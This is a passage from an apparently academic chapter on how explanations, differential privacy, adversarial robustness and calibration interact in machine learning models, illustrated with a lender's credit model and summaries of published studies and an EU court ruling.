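Suppose the lender replaces the attributions in the refusal letter with the nearest counterfactual, an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.8, and leaves out the applicant's own figures. The applicant knows those figures and can now work out the decision rule from one letter. A thief who already knows the rule learns less than from the attributions, because every refused applicant on the line through (0.4, 0.8) in the direction (2, −1) would receive the same counterfactual. If the letter also gives the probability of 0.378, the thief can calculate the applicant's position on that line and recover the exact income of 0.2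 and debt of 0.9.

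## What privacy protection does to explanations

Explanations computed only from a model trained with DP-SGD do not weaken the privacy guarantee for the lender's past borrowers, no matter how many decisions the lender explains. This follows from the post-processing rule. Let B be any set of attributions the lender might release. The released attribution falls in B exactly when training produces a model whose attribution falls in B. Differential privacy limits how much one borrower's record can change the probability of producing such a model, so the same limit applies to the probability that the released attribution falls in B.

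The rule leaves three things unprotected, as Oksuz and colleagues point out:

- **The person whose case the lender explains.** The refused applicant was not in the training data, so the attributions can still reveal their figures.
- **Other records that the explainer uses.** Someone who knows 99 of 100 reference incomes can calculate the last one from income's exact share.
- **The model itself.** Differential privacy hides what one record contributed to the weights, not the weights themselves.

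### Protecting the reference records

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, developed explanations that protect the reference records. Like LIME, their method fits a linear explanation φ around the case z, by minimising

(1/m) × Σ over x of α(‖x − z‖) × [φ · (x − z) − f(x)]²

where x runs over the m reference records, f is the model and α gives nearby records more weight. The method finds φ by gradient descent and adds normal noise to the gradient at every step, much as DP-SGD does. Instead of clipping gradients, Patel and colleagues require α to fall quickly with distance, which ensures that one record can change the gradient by at most 1/m.

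The noise can therefore be small when there are many reference records. With 1.49 million census records, the private explanation's loss exceeded that of the best linear explanation by an average of 0.00026 at ε = 0.1 and 0.0057 at ε = 0.01. On film reviews at ε = 0.1, an average of 3.9 of the five most influential words matched LIME's.

Each new explanation uses some of the privacy budget, the total ε the lender will allow. To save budget, Patel and colleagues reuse explanations already released. If a new case is very close to an earlier one, they return the earlier explanation, which uses no budget. Otherwise they start the gradient descent from a suitable earlier explanation, which usually takes fewer noisy steps. In their tests, about the first 100 requests used most of the budget. After 4,500 requests, they could explain further cases from the released explanations alone, using no more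 budget but with less accuracy. Cases in sparse parts of the data used more budget, so explaining unusual applicants would use the most.

These explanations give almost no protection to the training data of a model trained without differential privacy. One training record could change the model's answer for every reference record, so the bound on the privacy loss grows in proportion to m, the number of reference records, and guarantees practically nothing when m is a million.

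### Adding noise to one applicant's attribution

Protecting the applicant takes far more noise. Suppose the lender clips each attribution to between −1 and 1 and wants ε = 1 per feature. The guarantee now has to hold between any two sets of figures the applicant might have, and their attributions for a feature can differ by as much as 2. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε = 2. The average size of this noise is 2, more than twice the size of either true value (+0.4 and −0.9).

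Income's share would have the wrong sign in 41% of letters and debt's in 32%. In 35% of letters, income would appear to have counted against the applicant more than debt did. Releasing both shares uses a total privacy budget of ε = 2.

By comparison, if the lender clips incomes to between −3 and 3, one of 10,000 reference records can change the average income by at most 0.0006 and income's share by at most 0.0012. Laplace noise of scale 0.0012 then protects that record at ε = 1. This little noise is enough because the explanation barely depends on any one reference record, whereas it depends entirely on the applicant's figures.

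If an applicant requests an explanation repeatedly and the lender draws new noise each time, the explanations will conflict, and averaging 100 of them reduces the noise tenfold. Those 100 requests also raise the total ε from 2 to 200. The lender could store the first noisy answer and repeat it without raising ε further, but then an applicant who received a wrong sign could never correct it.

The applicant already knows their own income and debt, so the noise helps only if someone else obtains the letter. To reduce that risk, Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as encryption, limits on who can open stored reports, and deletion after a set time. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Allana, Dara and colleagues tested three defences against attacks that infer sensitive attributes from attributions: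 synthetic training data, differentially private training and noise. In the best case, the risk fell by 49.47% while the model and its explanations remained useful. That reduction applies to one attack and does not limit what a different attack could infer.

### A different model or a less faithful explanation

Private training can change an explanation without making it less faithful. Suppose the noise in DP-SGD changes the lender's weights from 2 and −1 to 1.4 and −1.1. The refused applicant's attributions become +0.28 and −0.99, which are exactly right for the model that now makes the decision. Adding noise to the attributions afterwards would make them unfaithful to that model.

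The largest comparison is by Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*. They trained 128 models on six image datasets and five sets of time series, with and without privacy protection, and applied nine attribution methods. Their measures capture different things:

| Measure | What it compares | What a worse score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity and perturbation curves | The attribution and the same model's response to altered inputs | Less faithfulness |
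| Sensitivity | Attributions before and after a tiny input change | Less stability |
| Continuity | Neighbouring values in the attribution | A more scattered map that is harder to read |
| Ground-truth concordance | The attribution and the region known to matter | A less faithful map, or a model that relies on the wrong region |

Saifullah and colleagues found that differential privacy made attributions harder to read and sometimes less faithful. Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were affected less than gradient methods. Combining differential privacy with federated learning, in which each data owner trains locally and shares only model updates, reduced these effects. Most of these results are reported as average ranks across models and datasets, which show the direction of an effect but not its size.

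The models themselves became much less accurate. With ε at about 5, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.6% on heart recordings, from 86.1% to 71.1% on images of skin lesions, and from 87.3% to 59.0% on photographs in 256 classes. On sensor readings from chip manufacturing, two different networks both scored 89.21% under differential privacy, probably because each gave the same answer for every input. No feature affects the output of such a model, so a faithful attribution would give every feature a score of zero.

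Patel and colleagues measured the two effects separately in networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 83.6% without privacy, 81% at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and 52% at ε = 0.5. They first measured the gap between each private explanation and the best explanation of the non-private network, which includes the change in the model. They then measured the gap between each private explanation and the best linear explanation of the same private network, which isolates the loss of faithfulness. Both gaps were largest at ε = 0.5. A network that labels similar reviews almost at random is hard to approximate with a linear function, so the same amount of noise in the explanation algorithm produces a larger error.

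In a similar test on faces, the attribution at ε = 0.5 was scattered across the image, and the pixels around the lips stood out only when privacy was weaker. The ε = 0.5 network was right only 51% of the time, so the scattered map may describe it accurately. Smoothing the map would hide the damage that private training did to the network.

### Tuning and filtering explanations

Because differential privacy has drawbacks, some researchers try to reduce leakage without a formal guarantee. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. Where a method has adjustable settings, their tool searches for the settings that leak least while keeping the explanations stable. For five methods without such settings, it clips extreme attributions, sets weak ones to zero and adds noise.

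The researchers measured leakage as the share of training images an attack could identify while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. The table shows results for a dataset of traffic signs. ProtoDash explains a prediction by showing similar examples, while Anchors does so by finding a part of the input that is enough to determine the prediction.

| Explanation method | Default settings | After DeepLeak | After DP-SGD (ε = 9) |
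|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| LIME | 21.5% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| ProtoDash | 53.0% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Anchors | 80.8% | 0.0% | 67.4% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the tool reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%. In their tests, usefulness fell in eight of the 45 combinations of method and dataset, by an average of at most 3.3%, and stayed the same or improved in the rest.

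However, they measured usefulness by stability, not faithfulness. They acknowledge that the added noise itself makes explanations change less when the input changes slightly, which counts as an improvement under this measure.

DP-SGD left 67.4% of training images exposed through Anchors, which does not contradict its guarantee. Differential privacy implies

share of members found ≤ e^ε × share of non-members flagged + δ

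At ε = 9, the right-hand side is about 8,100 × 0.1%, or more than 800%, so the bound does not limit the attack. At ε = 1, the bound would limit the attack to about 0.27% of members, provided the explainer did not use the training data.

The attack may also partly detect a difference between data distributions rather than membership. It trains on explanations from a shadow model, a stand-in whose training records the attacker knows. The stronger version of the attack took its non-members from a different distribution than its members. When both came from the same distribution, the attack identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on another dataset, CIFAR-10. Ben Hmida and colleagues say their defences give no formal guarantee and present them as a complement to differential privacy.

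Noise that visibly changes an explanation may barely hinder an attack. Oksuz and colleagues cite a defence that altered explanations and was meant to prevent model copying, but it changed the accuracy of the copies by less than one percentage point. Protecting only the predictions doesn't work either. When MemGuard altered a model's confidence scores to mislead attackers, membership attacks based on explanations still reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89.

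### Training against a known attack

*TIER* (Sharma, Fok and Thing, 2026) changes how the model trains. The method is designed to counter Liu and colleagues' attack, which alters important parts of an image and tracks the model's confidence. On CIFAR-100, hiding the most important 20% of pixels changed an ordinary network's predictions more for training images than for new ones. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was 4.6 for training images and 3.8 for new ones.

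TIER simulates this attack during training. For each image, it computes a gradient map, hides the top 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels, and adds a penalty to the usual loss L:

L + λ × (K + β × V)

K is the average change in the predictions, V is the variance across images of the drop in confidence, and λ and β set their weights. The penalty encourages the network to respond similarly to hidden pixels in every image.

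Across five datasets and seven explanation methods, the attack's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62–0.87 to 0.52–0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The networks lost one to seven percentage points of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues report that DP-SGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more, from 84% to 40%, even at ε = 100. But in DeepLeak's experiments, accuracy on the same dataset fell by only about 10% with stronger privacy, at ε = 8. The TIER comparison used only 10,000 training images, which may have put DP-SGD at a disadvantage.

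The explanations kept their appearance better than their faithfulness. For most explanation methods, the new maps had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the old ones. Faithfulness, measured as the correlation between a pixel's importance and its effect on the same network's output, was already low (0.02 to 0.11) and fell to almost nothing (−0.07 to 0.04). A user who compared the old and new maps by eye would not notice this loss.

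With 10% of pixels hidden, TIER also reversed the difference it was designed to conceal. Predictions for training images now changed less than those for new images (0.12 against 0.18), and statistical tests separated the two groups more clearly than before. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for this reversed pattern.

### Counterfactuals built from training records

Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, studied a case that the post-processing rule does not cover. They trained networks with DP-SGD, but the tool that produced the counterfactuals also used the training records. One of their two datasets contained 14,980 brain recordings (EEG), from which the network predicted whether a person's eyes were open. The results were:

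| ε | Network's accuracy | Attack's accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack's accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| No privacy | 96% | 58% | 77% |

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals greatly weaken the protection. The effect looks larger in the table than it is. An attacker who is right 26% of the time on a yes-or-no question could reverse every guess and be right 74% of the time, so the rise from 26% to 43% is no evidence of extra leakage. At ε = 3, the fair comparison is 73% against 79%. The increase from 58% to 77% without differential privacy is much clearer evidence.

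The researchers also tried active learning, which repeatedly adds the records the current model is least sure about and can leave many out of training. On its own, this kept the network's accuracy at 95% using 77% of the available records. It prevents people left out of training from being exposed as members, but may not protect those included. In one combination of active learning and DP-SGD at ε = 3, the share of training records that stayed hidden fell from 54% to 14% once the attacker had counterfactuals.

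If a model trained without differential privacy selects the records before DP-SGD runs, the privacy guarantee does not cover the selection, because removing one person could change which other people the model selects.

DP-SGD hardly affected the counterfactuals themselves. Their average distance from the original EEG records stayed between 5.78 and 6.22 at every ε. The study did not test whether people found the counterfactuals useful.

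### Using explanations to find leaks

Interpretability can also help protect privacy, because an auditor who can read a model can sometimes see where it would leak private information. If the lender used a decision tree, for example, the auditor could look for branches that only one past borrower reached, since the prediction there reveals that borrower's outcome. The lender could then merge those branches with their neighbours before releasing the model. Finding a similar weakness in a deep network requires indirect tests.

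Explanations can supply such tests. The difference that Sharma and colleagues found between training images and new ones suggests that their network had memorised details of its training images, and the gradient maps identified pixels on which it relied too heavily. A developer can run the same check before release, with the advantage of knowing exactly which records were in the training data. Patel and colleagues found another possible warning sign, the number of explanations that their method had to compute in full. For 500 cases from a region that one model had overfitted, the average was 87, compared with 58 for a model that had not overfitted. Neither check can prove that a model is safe, but either can show a developer where it may have overfitted.

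### When the law requires an explanation

A lender in the European Union cannot avoid these problems by refusing to explain. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

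The credit-scoring company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The lender might therefore have to show its weights to a regulator while giving the applicant only a counterfactual. A letter with enough noise to reverse the sign of income's share 41% of the time would probably not meet the court's standard, because it would often misstate how the lender had used the applicant's data.

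## Building one model with all four properties

A lender that has to explain its refusals also wants calibrated probabilities, resistance to manipulated figures and privacy for its past borrowers. Cresswell argues that applying the standard method for each property in turn is not enough, because a method that improves one property often damages another.

### Whether every pair of properties conflicts

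Cresswell considers the four properties and fairness, and for each of the ten pairs gives examples of each property harming the other. Cresswell concludes that harmful interactions are pervasive and that researchers should work on all the properties together.

The examples show that harm is possible, but they do not show how common or severe it is. Cresswell deliberately focused on harmful effects and acknowledges that beneficial ones exist. Cresswell argues that finding harm everywhere while considering only one main technique per property suggests that harm is common. This is weak evidence, because a single bad result in any setting counts as harm. Some examples also describe a difficulty rather than harm. For example, a prediction set is harder to explain than a single answer, but producing the set does not make the single answer harder to explain.

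In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) report that a defence against one risk can raise or lower other risks. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie these effects. If so, a developer could often predict a method's side effects by checking whether it makes the model depend more on individual training records.

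### Robust training and membership leakage

Adversarial training can make a model leak more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences, including three that train on attacked examples and three that train to reduce a proven upper limit on the damage an attack can do. On CIFAR-10, membership inference, which guesses whether an example was in the training set, was right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary network and 75.7% for an adversarially trained one.

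The adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of new ones. Someone who knows an image's true class can therefore attack the image and guess that it was in the training data only if the network still classifies it correctly. On an equal mix of training and new images, this rule alone would be right (96.1 + 53.4) / 2 = 74.7% of the time.

Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences increase leakage, but the three with proven limits did so on photographs of faces and not on pictures of clothing. On clothing, membership inference was right at most 53% of the time for networks with these three defences, compared with 57% for the ordinary network. The defended networks classified only 75% to 90% of their training pictures correctly, so they had probably memorised little.

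Song and colleagues also tried a penalty that makes the network's outputs on attacked images resemble its outputs on ordinary ones:

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 98.3% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| Faces | Adversarial | 96.7% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Faces | Adversarial with penalty | 94.8% | 88.5% | 63.1% |
| Clothing | Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
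| Clothing | Adversarial | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Clothing | Adversarial with penalty | 87.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

On the clothing data, the network trained with the penalty was far more robust than the ordinary one and leaked less, but it was about five percentage points less accurate. Greater robustness therefore does not have to come with more leakage.

### Private training, robustness and calibration

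In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) trained classifiers of handwritten digits with DP-SGD and attacked them with a method that needs only the network's decisions. When it altered images by a total length of 1, the attack fooled one ordinary network on 19.1% of them and a private version of that network on 95.3%. These figures measure how often altered images fooled the networks, though Cresswell cites them as success rates for membership inference.

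The harm depended heavily on the clipping limit C. With the noise level σ fixed at 1.3, the attack succeeded on 21.6% of images when C was 1 and on 86.9% when C was 10. Both networks have the same privacy guarantee, because DP-SGD scales its noise to C. Most of the lost robustness could therefore have been avoided without weakening the privacy guarantee. But on a second network design, even C = 1 raised the attack's success rate from 27.5% to 38.5%.

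Some private networks also looked more robust than they were. Projected gradient descent stopped improving before it had fooled them on every image, while the decision-only attack fooled them on more than 90%. Many of the networks' gradients were zero, which left the gradient-based attack with little information to use. A lender that tested only with projected gradient descent could wrongly conclude that private training had made its model more robust.

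Cresswell reports that clipping also worsens calibration. One likely reason is that clipping most shrinks the largest gradients, which come from the records the model predicts worst. A model that learns too little from these records can become overconfident.

Ensembles are a common way to estimate uncertainty, but under differential privacy, each additional model trained on the same records uses more of the privacy budget. Five models trained at ε = 2 can use a total of 10. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) instead estimates uncertainty by comparing the predictions of versions of one network saved during training. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee already covers those versions, so using them requires no extra budget. Rabanser found that many other uncertainty methods deteriorated under differential privacy, while this one still worked well for deciding when a model should decline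 to answer.

### Prediction sets under attack and under privacy

Prediction sets can leak information too. Cresswell cites *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) as showing that attackers who see them are better at membership inference.

The calibration records need protection too. The lender's threshold of 0.65 is the score of one of its 99 calibration borrowers. Adding noise to the threshold can protect that borrower, but the lender must then aim for a higher threshold to be sure of 90% coverage, which makes the sets larger. Noise that moves the threshold by three places in the ranking changes coverage by about three percentage points with 99 borrowers, but by about 0.03 points with 9,999.

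The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes conformal prediction sets smaller. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that, under strong attacks, the sets for networks without adversarial training contained nearly every class. In the same paper, two refined forms of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack but often enlarged the sets. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial training made the sets smaller. The results may differ because the comparisons use different baselines. Adversarial training can shrink the sets when an attack would otherwise make the network fail, and still enlarge them on ordinary inputs, where it tends to lower accuracy.

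### Many interpretable models of equal accuracy

A lender that wants an interpretable model may have thousands of good ones to choose from. The Rashomon set contains every model f for which

loss(f) + λ × complexity(f) ≤ lowest achievable value + t

where λ sets the penalty for complexity and t is a small tolerance. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied what this variety does to robustness and privacy. On credit records from the scoring company FICO, they found about 300,000 small decision trees within 0.01 of the best.

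A single small decision tree reveals little about its training data but is vulnerable to small changes in its input. Hsu and colleagues proved that the information a tree contains about its training data grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. But a small tree relies on few features, so changing one of them can reverse its decision. When an attacker could flip one yes-or-no feature per case, accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for all but one of the trees tested on three datasets. The test assumes that the true answer stays the same after the flip, which is doubtful if the feature is, for example, a missed payment.

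A lender that notices an attack could switch to another model in the set. Switching helps only if the two models disagree on the attacked cases, because their error rates on those cases can differ by no more than the share on which they disagree. If the attack makes the current model wrong on 80% of those cases and the replacement disagrees with it on 10%, the replacement is wrong on at least 70%.

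For linear models, an attack of length η aimed at a model with weights v shifts the score of another model with weights w by

η × ‖w‖ × cos(w, v)

The refused applicant reaches the lender's boundary by reporting 0.2 more income and 0.1 less debt, which raises the score by 0.5. Suppose the lender switches to one of the two alternative models that fit its records equally well. Under the model that ignores income, the same change raises the score only from −0.9 to −0.8, and the applicant is still refused. Under the model with a weight of 4 on income, the score rises from −0.1 to +0.8, so switching to that model would help the attacker.

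In tests on six datasets, trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree generally did better on the attacked cases, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of them. Hsu and colleagues also tested ten image classifiers that identify human-readable concepts before choosing a class. Attacks lowered the targeted model's accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%, while the other models scored 61.7% on the same images. Switching to another model recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy.

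Releasing several models reveals more about the data. If someone averages the predictions of m models drawn at random from a set of N, the expected distance from the true frequency of an outcome in the training data is at most

√[ (p − μ)² + (N − m) s² / ((N − 1) m) ]

where p is that frequency, and μ and s² are the mean and variance of all N predictions. Suppose 1,000 models are right on average and s is 0.2. The limit falls from 0.20 for one released model to 0.06 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

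This result concerns patterns in the data, not whether one person's record is included. For individual records, Hsu and colleagues proved that every model in the set stays in it when K of n records change, provided the tolerance grows by 2K/n. For one borrower in 10,000, that increase is 0.0002. The researchers argue that this stability limits membership inference. It does not provide differential privacy, because changing one record can still move a model at the edge into or out of the set.

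Hsu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training sets of 100 records from up to 200 released trees. Releasing more trees made the reconstruction more accurate, and so did choosing trees that differed more from one another. They suggest releasing no more models once the reconstruction error has fallen 35% below a baseline, or once extra models add little robustness. This rule allowed four trees for the FICO data and two for records of criminal defendants. They describe the 35% threshold as illustrative.

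The lender can avoid most of this leakage by keeping its spare models secret. But switching models also changes the explanations, so two people with identical figures could receive different reasons a week apart.

### Unavoidable conflicts

Cresswell calls for theorems that establish when these properties cannot be combined, but gives none for the four discussed here. Any such theorem would also have to assume that the model is accurate, because a model that predicts 55.8% for everyone can have all four properties. Tsipras and colleagues proved a link between robustness and accuracy, but only for data of the kind they constructed.

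One conflict follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a letter states whether income counted for or against the applicant, and is right with probability q in either case. If the lender wants the letter itself to hide the applicant's figures, with δ = 0, then

q ≤ e^ε × (1 − q), so q ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the letter can be correct at most 73.1% of the time, and 99% accuracy requires an ε of at least 4.6. No algorithm can remove this limit, because the statement depends on the same information that the privacy guarantee hides. The lender can avoid the conflict only by controlling who reads the letter.

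The conflicts that Song and Boenisch and their colleagues measured are different, because a penalty or a lower clipping limit greatly reduced them. Combining adversarial training with DP-SGD is harder mainly for practical reasons. Training on several attacked copies of each record takes more time and memory. The training program also has to combine the gradients from a record's copies before clipping, because if it clipped each copy separately, a borrower with ten copies could have ten times the permitted influence.

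### A design for the lender

Cresswell advises developers to rank the properties before building a model and then measure how each change affects all of them. The lender, for example, might rank explanation first, because the law requires it, and keep its two-weight model.

It trains the model on 10,000 past borrowers with DP-SGD, using all the records in each of 100 steps, with C = 0.5 and σ = 20. This gives ε of about 2 at δ = 0.00001. The noise in the average gradient is 20 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.001 per step. At a learning rate of 1, this noise typically shifts each weight by no more than about 0.01 in total, so the attributions barely change. With 100 borrowers, the noise would be a hundred times larger.

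Clipping may still have distorted the probabilities, and more records would not correct that. The lender therefore recalibrates on a second group of 10,000 borrowers, sorted into ten bins of about 1,000. Adding noise to the counts uses a privacy budget of ε = 1 and barely changes each bin's repayment rate. Recalibration changes only how the lender converts scores into probabilities, so the attributions of the score stay the same. The lender uses a third group to set the threshold for the prediction sets. Each borrower belongs to only one group, so the groups' privacy budgets are not added together.

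For robustness, the lender again assumes that applicants can shift each figure by up to 0.2, which changes the score by at most 2 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. It approves scores above 0.6 immediately and asks for documents when a score is between 0 and 0.6. If income and debt are independent and normally distributed, about 11% of applicants fall in this range. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 would also stop the manipulation, but the lender would then refuse honest applicants in that range. The document check leaves the model and its explanations unchanged, though the lender has to collect more personal information.

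Each reader then receives a different explanation:

| Reader | Explanation | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The nearest figures that would have passed: income 0.4, debt 0.8 | None |
| Loan officer | Attributions of +0.4 and −0.9 | Probability of 0.378 and the set {repay, default} |
| Regulator | The weights, training code and privacy accounts | Calibration error and coverage for separate groups of applicants |

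The applicant's letter leaves out the probability because it would help a thief recover the exact figures. Anyone who returns with the recommended figures falls in the range where the lender asks for documents, so the advice is of little use to someone who only shifts money for a day. The loan officer can see from the prediction set that the case needs a closer look.

The regulator needs separate results for each group because an average can hide deliberate abuse. Rabanser showed that someone can make a model falsely uncertain about chosen cases, as a pretext for denying people service, while its overall accuracy stays high. Calibration checks can expose this, because the model would be right far more often on those cases than its stated confidence implies.

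This design is simple because the model has only two weights. A deep network might predict repayment better, but its attributions would usually be approximations, the privacy noise would affect millions of weights, and the lender could not calculate the worst effect of a shift of 0.2 with a short sum. Before choosing a deep network, the lender should measure how many defaults any extra accuracy would prevent.
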